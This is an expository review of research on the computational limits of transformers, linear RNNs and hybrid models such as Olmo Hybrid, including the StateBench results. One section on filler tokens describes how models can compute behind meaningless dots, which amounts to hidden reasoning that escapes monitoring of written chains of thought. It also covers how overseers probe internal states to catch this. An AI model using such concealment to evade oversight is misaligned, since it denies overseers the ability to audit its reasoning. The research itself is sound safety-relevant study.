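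In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) sketch a proof that transformers with logarithmically many intermediate steps can solve only problems in TC0. This is a tighter limit than their original one, and they credit it to Li, Liu, Zhou and Ma.

### Looping and padding

Writing a long chain of thought is slow because the model must generate the tokens one at a time. Merrill told Quanta Magazine that chain of thought "might not be the most economical way" around the limits of a single pass. He and Sabharwal have since studied two alternatives that keep more of the transformer's parallelism.

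A looped transformer applies the same block of layers repeatedly, so it can use more depth on longer inputs without more parameters. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* proves that about $\log_2 n$ rounds are enough to recognise any regular language on inputs of $n$ symbols. Each round combines neighbouring pieces of the input in pairs. An input of 1,024 symbols needs on the order of 10 rounds, compared with about 1,024 written steps. Looping reduces waiting time more than total computation, because each round in the paper's construction runs eight layers over all 1,024 positions.

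The theorem also has a version for ordinary transformers, which need $4\lceil\log_2 n\rceil + 5$ layers for inputs of length $n$. By this formula, 32 layers are enough for 64 symbols and 80 layers for about 260,000.

To see whether training finds such solutions, Merrill and Sabharwal trained ordinary transformers on the swap problem and recorded the longest input on which each was at least 95% accurate. Doubling that length took about 4.8 more layers, close to the four in the theorem. Doubling the width of a six-layer model added only about seven symbols to the length. The fits are good, but they rest on the best of several runs at seven depths and four widths, and the models had to be trained on short sequences first.

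Padding means adding blank tokens to the input. The model doesn't have to generate them, so it can process them all in the same pass. This makes the equivalent circuit wider but no deeper, so a transformer with polynomially many blank tokens stays in TC0. In *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025), Merrill and Sabharwal proved that such transformers can solve every problem in TC0.

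The proof uses the blanks to evaluate logical formulas. If a formula states that some three positions in the text have a certain property, there are $n^3$ combinations to check, and each gets its own blank token. In general, a formula with $k$ variables needs $n^k$ blanks. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) found that exact results of this kind hold under different assumptions about attention, precision and width.

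Transformers can also combine padding with looping. With polynomial padding and about $\log n$ rounds, they can solve exactly the problems that threshold circuits of logarithmic depth can solve, including finding paths in networks. With more rounds, up to any fixed power of $\log n$, they can solve every problem that theorists regard as efficiently parallelisable. A transformer with a polynomial chain of thought can probably solve more. It can evaluate a logic circuit of any depth given in the input, which these looped models can't do unless every problem in P can be efficiently parallelised.

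### Can a model reason with meaningless tokens?

If blank tokens add computational power, a model could do useful work while writing meaningless text. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) tested this by replacing the chain of thought with a row of dots.

Their main task, 3SUM, asks whether a list contains three entries whose digits in each position add up to a number ending in 0. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three entries qualify because 1 + 7 + 2 and 0 + 3 + 7 both end in 0. A transformer can use a separate dot to add up each pair of entries, and its next layer can look for a third entry that completes the sum.

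The researchers used a transformer with four layers and 34 million parameters. On lists of 12 three-digit entries, it got every answer right with dots. Without them it got 66% right, which is close to guessing, despite training five times as long. On lists of six, it could learn the task with or without dots. In a second task, the model had to count pairs that add up to zero after undoing a code revealed only at the end of the input. It reached 93.6% accuracy with dots, 95.1% with written intermediate steps and 78.7% with neither.

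The models needed special training data to learn to use the dots. Half of the 3SUM examples contained dots, and the other half spelled out the sum of every pair in a fixed order, which showed the model a method it could run in parallel. Models trained on dots alone did no better than models that answered at once. When the training chains had later steps that depended on earlier ones, as in ordinary reasoning, the training failed to carry over to dots in eight of nine runs.

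Pfau and colleagues thought these results posed a problem for AI oversight. The usual safety methods evaluate the text a model produces, but a row of filler dots reveals nothing about the computation behind it. They warned of "unauditable, hidden computations" that have less and less to do with the written reasoning. They also noted that commercial models of the time, such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, gained nothing from filler, but said this might change with scale or suitable training data.

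Larger, more recent models do benefit from filler tokens. In December 2025, Ryan Greenblatt reported in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* that filler raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 45% to 51% on maths problems answered without a chain of thought. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested 13 frontier models in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* and found gains of up to 13 percentage points. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) found that filler raised the accuracy of the open model DeepSeek V3 on systems of equations from 31% to 61%. None of these gains required special training by the researchers, so the trouble Pfau and colleagues had teaching a small model to use filler was a poor guide to what larger models would learn.

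The amount a model can hide this way has theoretical limits. Dots let it do more work in parallel but add no sequential steps, so they can't replace a written chain on long swap problems if TC0 and NC1 differ. The limit is stricter for transformers with hard attention. Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) proved in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* that these models would need more than polynomially many dots to decide whether a string has an odd number of 1s, while a written chain needs only about one token per symbol.

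These limits are only partly reassuring. Much useful computation is parallel or short enough for a single pass. When a problem does need a chain, the theorems only require the tokens to carry information from one step to the next. As He and colleagues note about their own results, the chain need not be faithful or readable to people.

Overseers can also look inside the model. With help from another language model, Brauer and colleagues recovered 82% to 94% of the intermediate results from the internal states of DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 at the filler positions. When they swapped the stored states at those positions between pairs of questions about systems of equations, the model's answer changed about 35% of the time, so the model does use what it computes there. But the tasks were simple, and the researchers could check the decoding because they knew the intermediate values in advance. An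 overseer of a model doing unfamiliar work would not know them.

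## Has the theory led to better language models?

Chain of thought, padding and looping let a transformer do more computation with its existing layers. Another option is to replace some of those layers. An RNN can solve the five-object swap problem because it updates its state after every swap. In the early 2020s, researchers worked out how to train some RNNs almost as fast as transformers. The best known were state-space models such as S4 and Mamba. They carry a state through the text, so they looked well suited to state tracking, which means working out the current state of something after a long series of updates. But in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024), Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal proved that S4, Mamba and similar models have much the same limits as transformers.

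### Why S4 and Mamba can't track swaps

Both models are linear RNNs, which update their state by the rule

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t$$

where $h_t$ is the state after $t$ symbols, $x_t$ is a vector for the current symbol, and $A_t$ and $B_t$ are matrices. If the state starts at zero, then after three symbols it is

$$h_3 = A_3A_2B_1x_1 + A_3B_2x_2 + B_3x_3.$$

So a symbol's effect on the state depends on the product of all the later $A$ matrices. A computer can combine these matrices in pairs, just like the swaps, so $n$ steps take about $\log_2 n$ rounds. Older RNNs such as the LSTM apply a nonlinear function at every step, so their steps can't be combined this way.

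In S4, $A$ is the same at every step. The product is therefore a power of $A$, so a symbol's effect depends on how long ago it came, not on what came after it. Constant-depth threshold circuits can compute these powers and add up the terms, so S4 is in TC0, like the transformer.

Mamba's matrix changes with the input, but it is diagonal, so it multiplies each number in the state by a separate number. The order of these multiplications doesn't affect the result, and threshold circuits can do them in constant depth. Using a fixed number of layers increases the depth only by a constant factor, so Mamba is also in TC0.

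If $A_t$ can be any matrix that depends on the input, the order in which the matrices are multiplied starts to matter. Suppose the state is a list of five objects and each $A_t$ swaps two of them. Applying the matrices to the starting list in sequence gives the final arrangement, so one layer solves the swap problem.

In the experiments in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, Mamba-style models did perform poorly at state tracking. A version of S4 with an input-dependent matrix learned to compose permutations with a single layer, as an ordinary RNN does. The paper left open whether such a model would be practical at large scale. Multiplying two unrestricted $d \times d$ matrices takes about $d^3$ operations by the usual method, compared with $d$ for diagonal ones.

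### A cheaper matrix that can still swap

A swap changes very little, so it doesn't need a full matrix. Take a state of two numbers and let $k = (1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$. Then

$$I - kk^\top = \frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad I - 2kk^\top = \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The first matrix turns the state (3, 7) into (5, 5), which loses the order of the numbers. The second turns it into (7, 3). DeltaNet, a linear RNN developed by other researchers, uses matrices of the form $I - \beta kk^\top$ and computes $\beta$ and $k$ from the current symbol. Originally $\beta$ stayed between 0 and 1. In 2025 Riccardo Grazzi and colleagues showed that DeltaNet can track state if $\beta$ can go up to 2. This lets the matrix have a negative eigenvalue, which in the example changes the difference between the two numbers from −4 to 4.

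Merrill co-wrote the 2025 paper on RWKV-7, an open language model with up to 2.9 billion parameters. RWKV-7 uses a similar matrix, a diagonal one minus the product of two vectors. The paper includes a proof that the model can recognise every regular language.

*Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* (Merrill, Jiang and colleagues, March 2026) works out how much parallelism linear RNNs lose in exchange for this extra power. The entries of a matrix product are sums of products, so a circuit that adds and multiplies numbers can compute them in logarithmic depth. This puts linear RNNs in a class called PNC1, which contains NC1 and is probably only slightly larger. DeltaNet and RWKV-7 can solve the hardest problems in PNC1.

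Nonlinear RNNs can compute more than linear ones, but they probably need circuits with a depth of about $(\log n)^2$, where $n$ is the number of tokens. For contexts of 64,000 to a million tokens, $\log_2 n$ is 16 to 20 and its square is 256 to 400. At these lengths, a linear RNN needs only about three times the depth of an NC1 circuit. When Merrill and colleagues trained small models, only nonlinear RNNs did well at deciding whether two points in a graph are connected. DeltaNet-style models could learn to multiply a long series of matrices, but transformers and Mamba couldn't.

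These results weaken Merrill and Sabharwal's earlier suggestion that any architecture as parallel as the transformer would have similar limits. Linear RNNs are nearly as parallel, yet they can solve the swap problem. There still seems to be a tradeoff between parallelism and what a model can compute, but transformers can't compute everything that their level of parallelism allows.

### Why mix recurrence with attention?

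RNNs, in turn, have limited memory. With log precision, an RNN's state has at most $n^c$ possible values for some constant $c$, but there are $2^n$ strings of $n$ bits. The RNN therefore can't store a long list well enough to report any given entry, whereas a transformer can use attention to look it up. A hybrid model has both RNN and transformer layers.

In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) proved that hybrids can also do things that neither kind of layer can do alone. Suppose a program has a list of bits, 0 1 1 0, and variables that store positions in it, counted from zero. If *a* is 0 and *b* is 2, the bit at position *a* is 0. After the program swaps *a* and *b*, the bit at position *a* is 1. With five variables and many swaps, a transformer can't track the variables (if TC0 and NC1 differ), and with a long list, an RNN can't store the bits. A hybrid can track the variables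 with a recurrent layer and then fetch the bit with an attention layer.

If the input also has polynomially many blank tokens, hybrids can solve every problem in NC1. The proof uses Barrington's method for translating any such problem into a list of swaps. Attention layers write out the list across the blank tokens, and a recurrent layer computes the result.

Small models trained on code-like versions of these tasks performed largely as the theory predicted. The transformer failed on long lists of swaps, the linear RNN failed on long lists of bits, and the hybrid was almost perfect on both tasks and on the combined one. Without negative eigenvalues, the hybrid's accuracy fell to 36% on lists of 128 swaps and to 57% on the combined task, where guessing gives 50%.

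Hybrids still have limits. *Improving the Expressive Power of Hybrid Sequence Models via Multi-Hop Retrieval* (Eitan, Yehudai and Maron, 2026) proves that a block with one attention layer and any fixed number of recurrent layers must grow with the square root of the table size to do two lookups in a row, such as finding a person's father and then the father's birthplace. Real hybrids stack several such blocks, so this is a reason to keep enough attention layers rather than to avoid hybrids.

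### Olmo Hybrid against Olmo 3

Merrill led 21 co-authors in training a hybrid large enough to compare with a standard language model. Olmo Hybrid has 7 billion parameters and three recurrent layers for every attention layer. The recurrent layers use Gated DeltaNet, a version of DeltaNet which can let old contents of its memory fade, modified to allow negative eigenvalues. The team trained the model on up to 6 trillion tokens and compared it with Olmo 3, AI2's transformer of the same size. Three quarters of Olmo 3's layers attend only to a window of recent text, and the team replaced those with recurrent layers.

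Olmo Hybrid reached Olmo 3's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, with 49% fewer training tokens. It predicted web text from Common Crawl as well as Olmo 3 did with 35% fewer. Its final scores were less one-sided:

| Benchmark group | Olmo 3, pretraining | Olmo Hybrid, pretraining | Olmo 3, mid-training | Olmo Hybrid, mid-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 23.3 | 27.0 | 59.8 | 61.2 |
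| Code | 19.6 | 17.1 | 32.1 | 32.9 |
| Multiple choice, science | 64.0 | 67.4 | 67.3 | 70.9 |
| Multiple choice, other | 71.9 | 75.5 | 78.2 | 81.3 |
| General question answering | 68.5 | 66.8 | 71.3 | 73.6 |

After pretraining, the hybrid was worse at code and general question answering. After mid-training, a shorter stage on selected data, it was ahead in every group, but by less than one point in code. The code results don't quite fit the theory, because running code is the main example of what hybrids can do and transformers can't.

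The models differed in more than architecture. Olmo Hybrid used the data mix of the larger Olmo 3 32B, a different learning-rate schedule and a doubled batch size in mid-training. It also had slightly more parameters, 7.0 billion against 6.8 billion, although the team reduced its width by the equivalent of two attention heads to keep the sizes close. An early trial with the original 7B data showed similar trends, so the data mix probably doesn't explain the whole gain.

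Only part of the hybrid's gain on long texts can be credited to its architecture. On RULER, a test of finding and using information in long inputs, the hybrid scored 85.0 at 64,000 tokens and Olmo 3 scored 70.9, but the two models used different methods to extend their context. With Olmo 3's method, the hybrid scored 76.9, so the architecture accounts for about 6 of the 14 points. The hybrid's score of 85.0 came with a newer method that removes the transformer's position information. Merrill and colleagues suggest that this method suits hybrids because the recurrent layers keep track of position anyway. They report no result for Olmo 3 with the newer method, so we can't tell how much it would have helped that model. At 4,000 tokens, Olmo 3 scored higher than the hybrid, 95.8 to 92.8.

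The gains also didn't carry over fully to reasoning. After the final stage of instruction training, the hybrid got 10.2% on the 2025 AIME maths competition, while Olmo 3 got 20.4%. The team had reused training data made for Olmo 3 and had trouble with numerical errors in the recurrent layers, so the lower score may be due more to immature training methods than to the architecture.

### Does more expressive power make a model learn faster?

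To get a cleaner comparison, the team trained small transformers and hybrids of 60 million to 1 billion parameters on identical data. They then fitted the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, with the usual formula

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. With both exponents fixed at 0.22, $B$ was 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the transformer, and the confidence intervals didn't overlap. This 12% difference is larger than it looks. Because the last term shrinks so slowly with more data, the hybrid needs only about 57% as many tokens to bring it down to the same size.

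Projections to larger models are much less certain. The fitted curves imply that a hybrid with 70 billion parameters would need 1.9 times fewer tokens, but a model that size is far outside the range of the experiments. When the team let the exponents vary, the confidence intervals became too wide to distinguish the two architectures.

Merrill and colleagues offer an explanation for why a language model that can track swaps should learn history or biology from less text. They start from an existing model of scaling, which treats predicting text as many small tasks, some common and most rare. In this account, a language model learns a task after it has seen $T$ examples of it. As the training data grows, rarer tasks reach this threshold one after another, and the loss falls along a smooth curve.

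They then suppose that a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the tasks are beyond an architecture's expressive power. The model can still approximate such a task by memorising common cases, but this takes $T'$ examples, where $T'$ is larger than $T$. If the approximation ends up equally good, then

$$B \propto (1-\varepsilon)\,T^{\beta} + \varepsilon\,T'^{\beta}.$$

A more expressive architecture has a smaller $\varepsilon$ and therefore a smaller $B$, while the exponent stays the same, which matches the pattern in the experiments. In a version where memorising also takes more parameters, a model that memorises has fewer left for everything else, so extra expressive power can help even with unrelated tasks.

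The argument shows how expressive power could improve scaling, but the size of the effect depends on numbers that nobody has measured. Suppose the hybrid can express every task and the transformer can express all but one in ten. The transformer would then need nearly 50 times as many examples of each task it can't express to account for the measured gap in $B$. That seems like a lot, but the multiple would be smaller if such tasks made up a larger share of ordinary text.

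The team's ablations give mixed evidence. Hybrids with Mamba layers, which stay in TC0, did worse than hybrids with Gated DeltaNet, as the theory would suggest. But removing the negative eigenvalues made almost no difference. At 1 billion parameters, the average error on the benchmarks was 0.669 bits per byte with them and 0.667 without, compared with 0.682 for the transformer. In the small code-like tasks, the hybrid could no longer track swaps after the same change, so that ability probably isn't what made it better at ordinary text. Merrill and colleagues acknowledge the conflict and mention other possible causes, such as more stable training.

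Other developers' choices support the same conclusion. Qwen 3.5 and Kimi Linear, two large Chinese hybrids, use similar recurrent layers without negative eigenvalues. Hybrids also have a more practical appeal, because a recurrent layer needs much less memory than an attention layer. In Olmo Hybrid, each recurrent layer stores about 1 megabyte per text, compared with 16 megabytes for a windowed attention layer with a common memory-saving design.

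### StateBench: which kinds of state tracking matter?

Swapping variables is the hardest kind of state tracking, and easier kinds may be more common. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) divides state tracking into four levels and introduces StateBench, a set of tests for each level. The researchers trained models with 275 million parameters on lists of 8 to 256 updates and tested them on lists of up to 64,000 updates.

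| Level | Typical update | Transformer | Gated DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-trivial | set *x* to 4, once and for all | fails on much longer lists | correct at all lengths |
| Aperiodic | overwrite *x* with 2 | fails on much longer lists | correct at all lengths |
| Soluble | add 5 to *x* | fails on much longer lists | correct at all lengths |
| General | swap *x* and *y* | doesn't fully learn even the training lengths | correct up to about 10 times the training length |

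Hybrids behaved much like Gated DeltaNet. The transformers fell far short of their theoretical limit. The paper proves that, if TC0 and NC1 differ, an idealised transformer with log precision can solve the first three levels and no others, but the trained transformers didn't learn solutions that work at every length.

Gated DeltaNet also handled the first three levels without negative eigenvalues. This was surprising because earlier theory had suggested that it couldn't even tell odd counts from even ones. That theory assumed exact arithmetic. In the paper's example, repeating an update should leave the state unchanged after the first time, but rounding makes the state alternate between (9, 8)/25 and (10, 7)/25, which is enough to tell odd from even.

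The researchers also tested models that had learned from ordinary text, including Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid. Both got about 90% right on the aperiodic level, and their accuracy fell as the lists grew. On the general level, all the models scored at chance at every length, even though the researchers wrote each problem in six formats and counted only the best result.

Olmo Hybrid has the expressive power to track swaps but apparently didn't learn to do it in a form that StateBench can detect. Hard state tracking is therefore an unlikely explanation for its better benchmark scores, and the easier levels of state tracking are a more plausible one. Recurrent layers can handle those levels without negative eigenvalues, which would fit the ablation, and small transformers generalised poorly on them. But no experiment has yet shown that easier state tracking causes the gain.

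The commercial models Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna did well on the two easier levels. On the two harder levels, their performance fell to chance once the input reached somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. The researchers didn't test Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, which may do better. The theorems about a single pass don't explain these failures, since a model that writes down the state after each update can solve all four levels. An agent that can run code could also solve them with a short program.

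Hard state tracking may still matter for programming. In a benchmark of short Python functions, many examples were highly sensitive, meaning that for most steps, changing a variable at that step could change the output. Soluble and general problems share this property, which is mostly absent from the easier levels.

### Formal languages as training data, and batch size

Merrill has also contributed to language models without a new architecture. In *Between Circuits and Chomsky* (2025), which won an ACL award, Hu, Merrill and their colleagues trained transformers on formal languages before training them on English. They expected this to help most when the formal language has nested dependencies, as human languages do, and is simple enough for a transformer to recognise. Languages of matching brackets worked well. With this initial training, a model with 1 billion parameters reached the same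 loss with a third fewer tokens and did better on tests of grammar.

This is probably the most direct use of formal language theory to improve a model. However, the evidence for the second condition was modest, and the model was trained on only 1.6 billion tokens of English, compared with 6 trillion for Olmo Hybrid. The saving might shrink or disappear with more data.

Merrill also co-wrote the reports on OLMo, OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 with many other researchers. For these models he worked with Shane Arora, Groeneveld and Hannaneh Hajishirzi on *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025). The batch size is the amount of text a model processes between updates to its parameters. Large batches make it easier to spread the work over many chips, but above a critical size they waste data. The four researchers measured this size directly by continuing training from the same checkpoint with different batch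 sizes. They found that it starts near zero, rises quickly and then levels off, so they started with small batches and enlarged them during training. A 1-billion-parameter OLMo model trained this way reached a slightly better loss than the original with 43% fewer updates. The Olmo Hybrid team doubled the batch size in mid-training because of this method, which is empirical and does not draw on circuit complexity.
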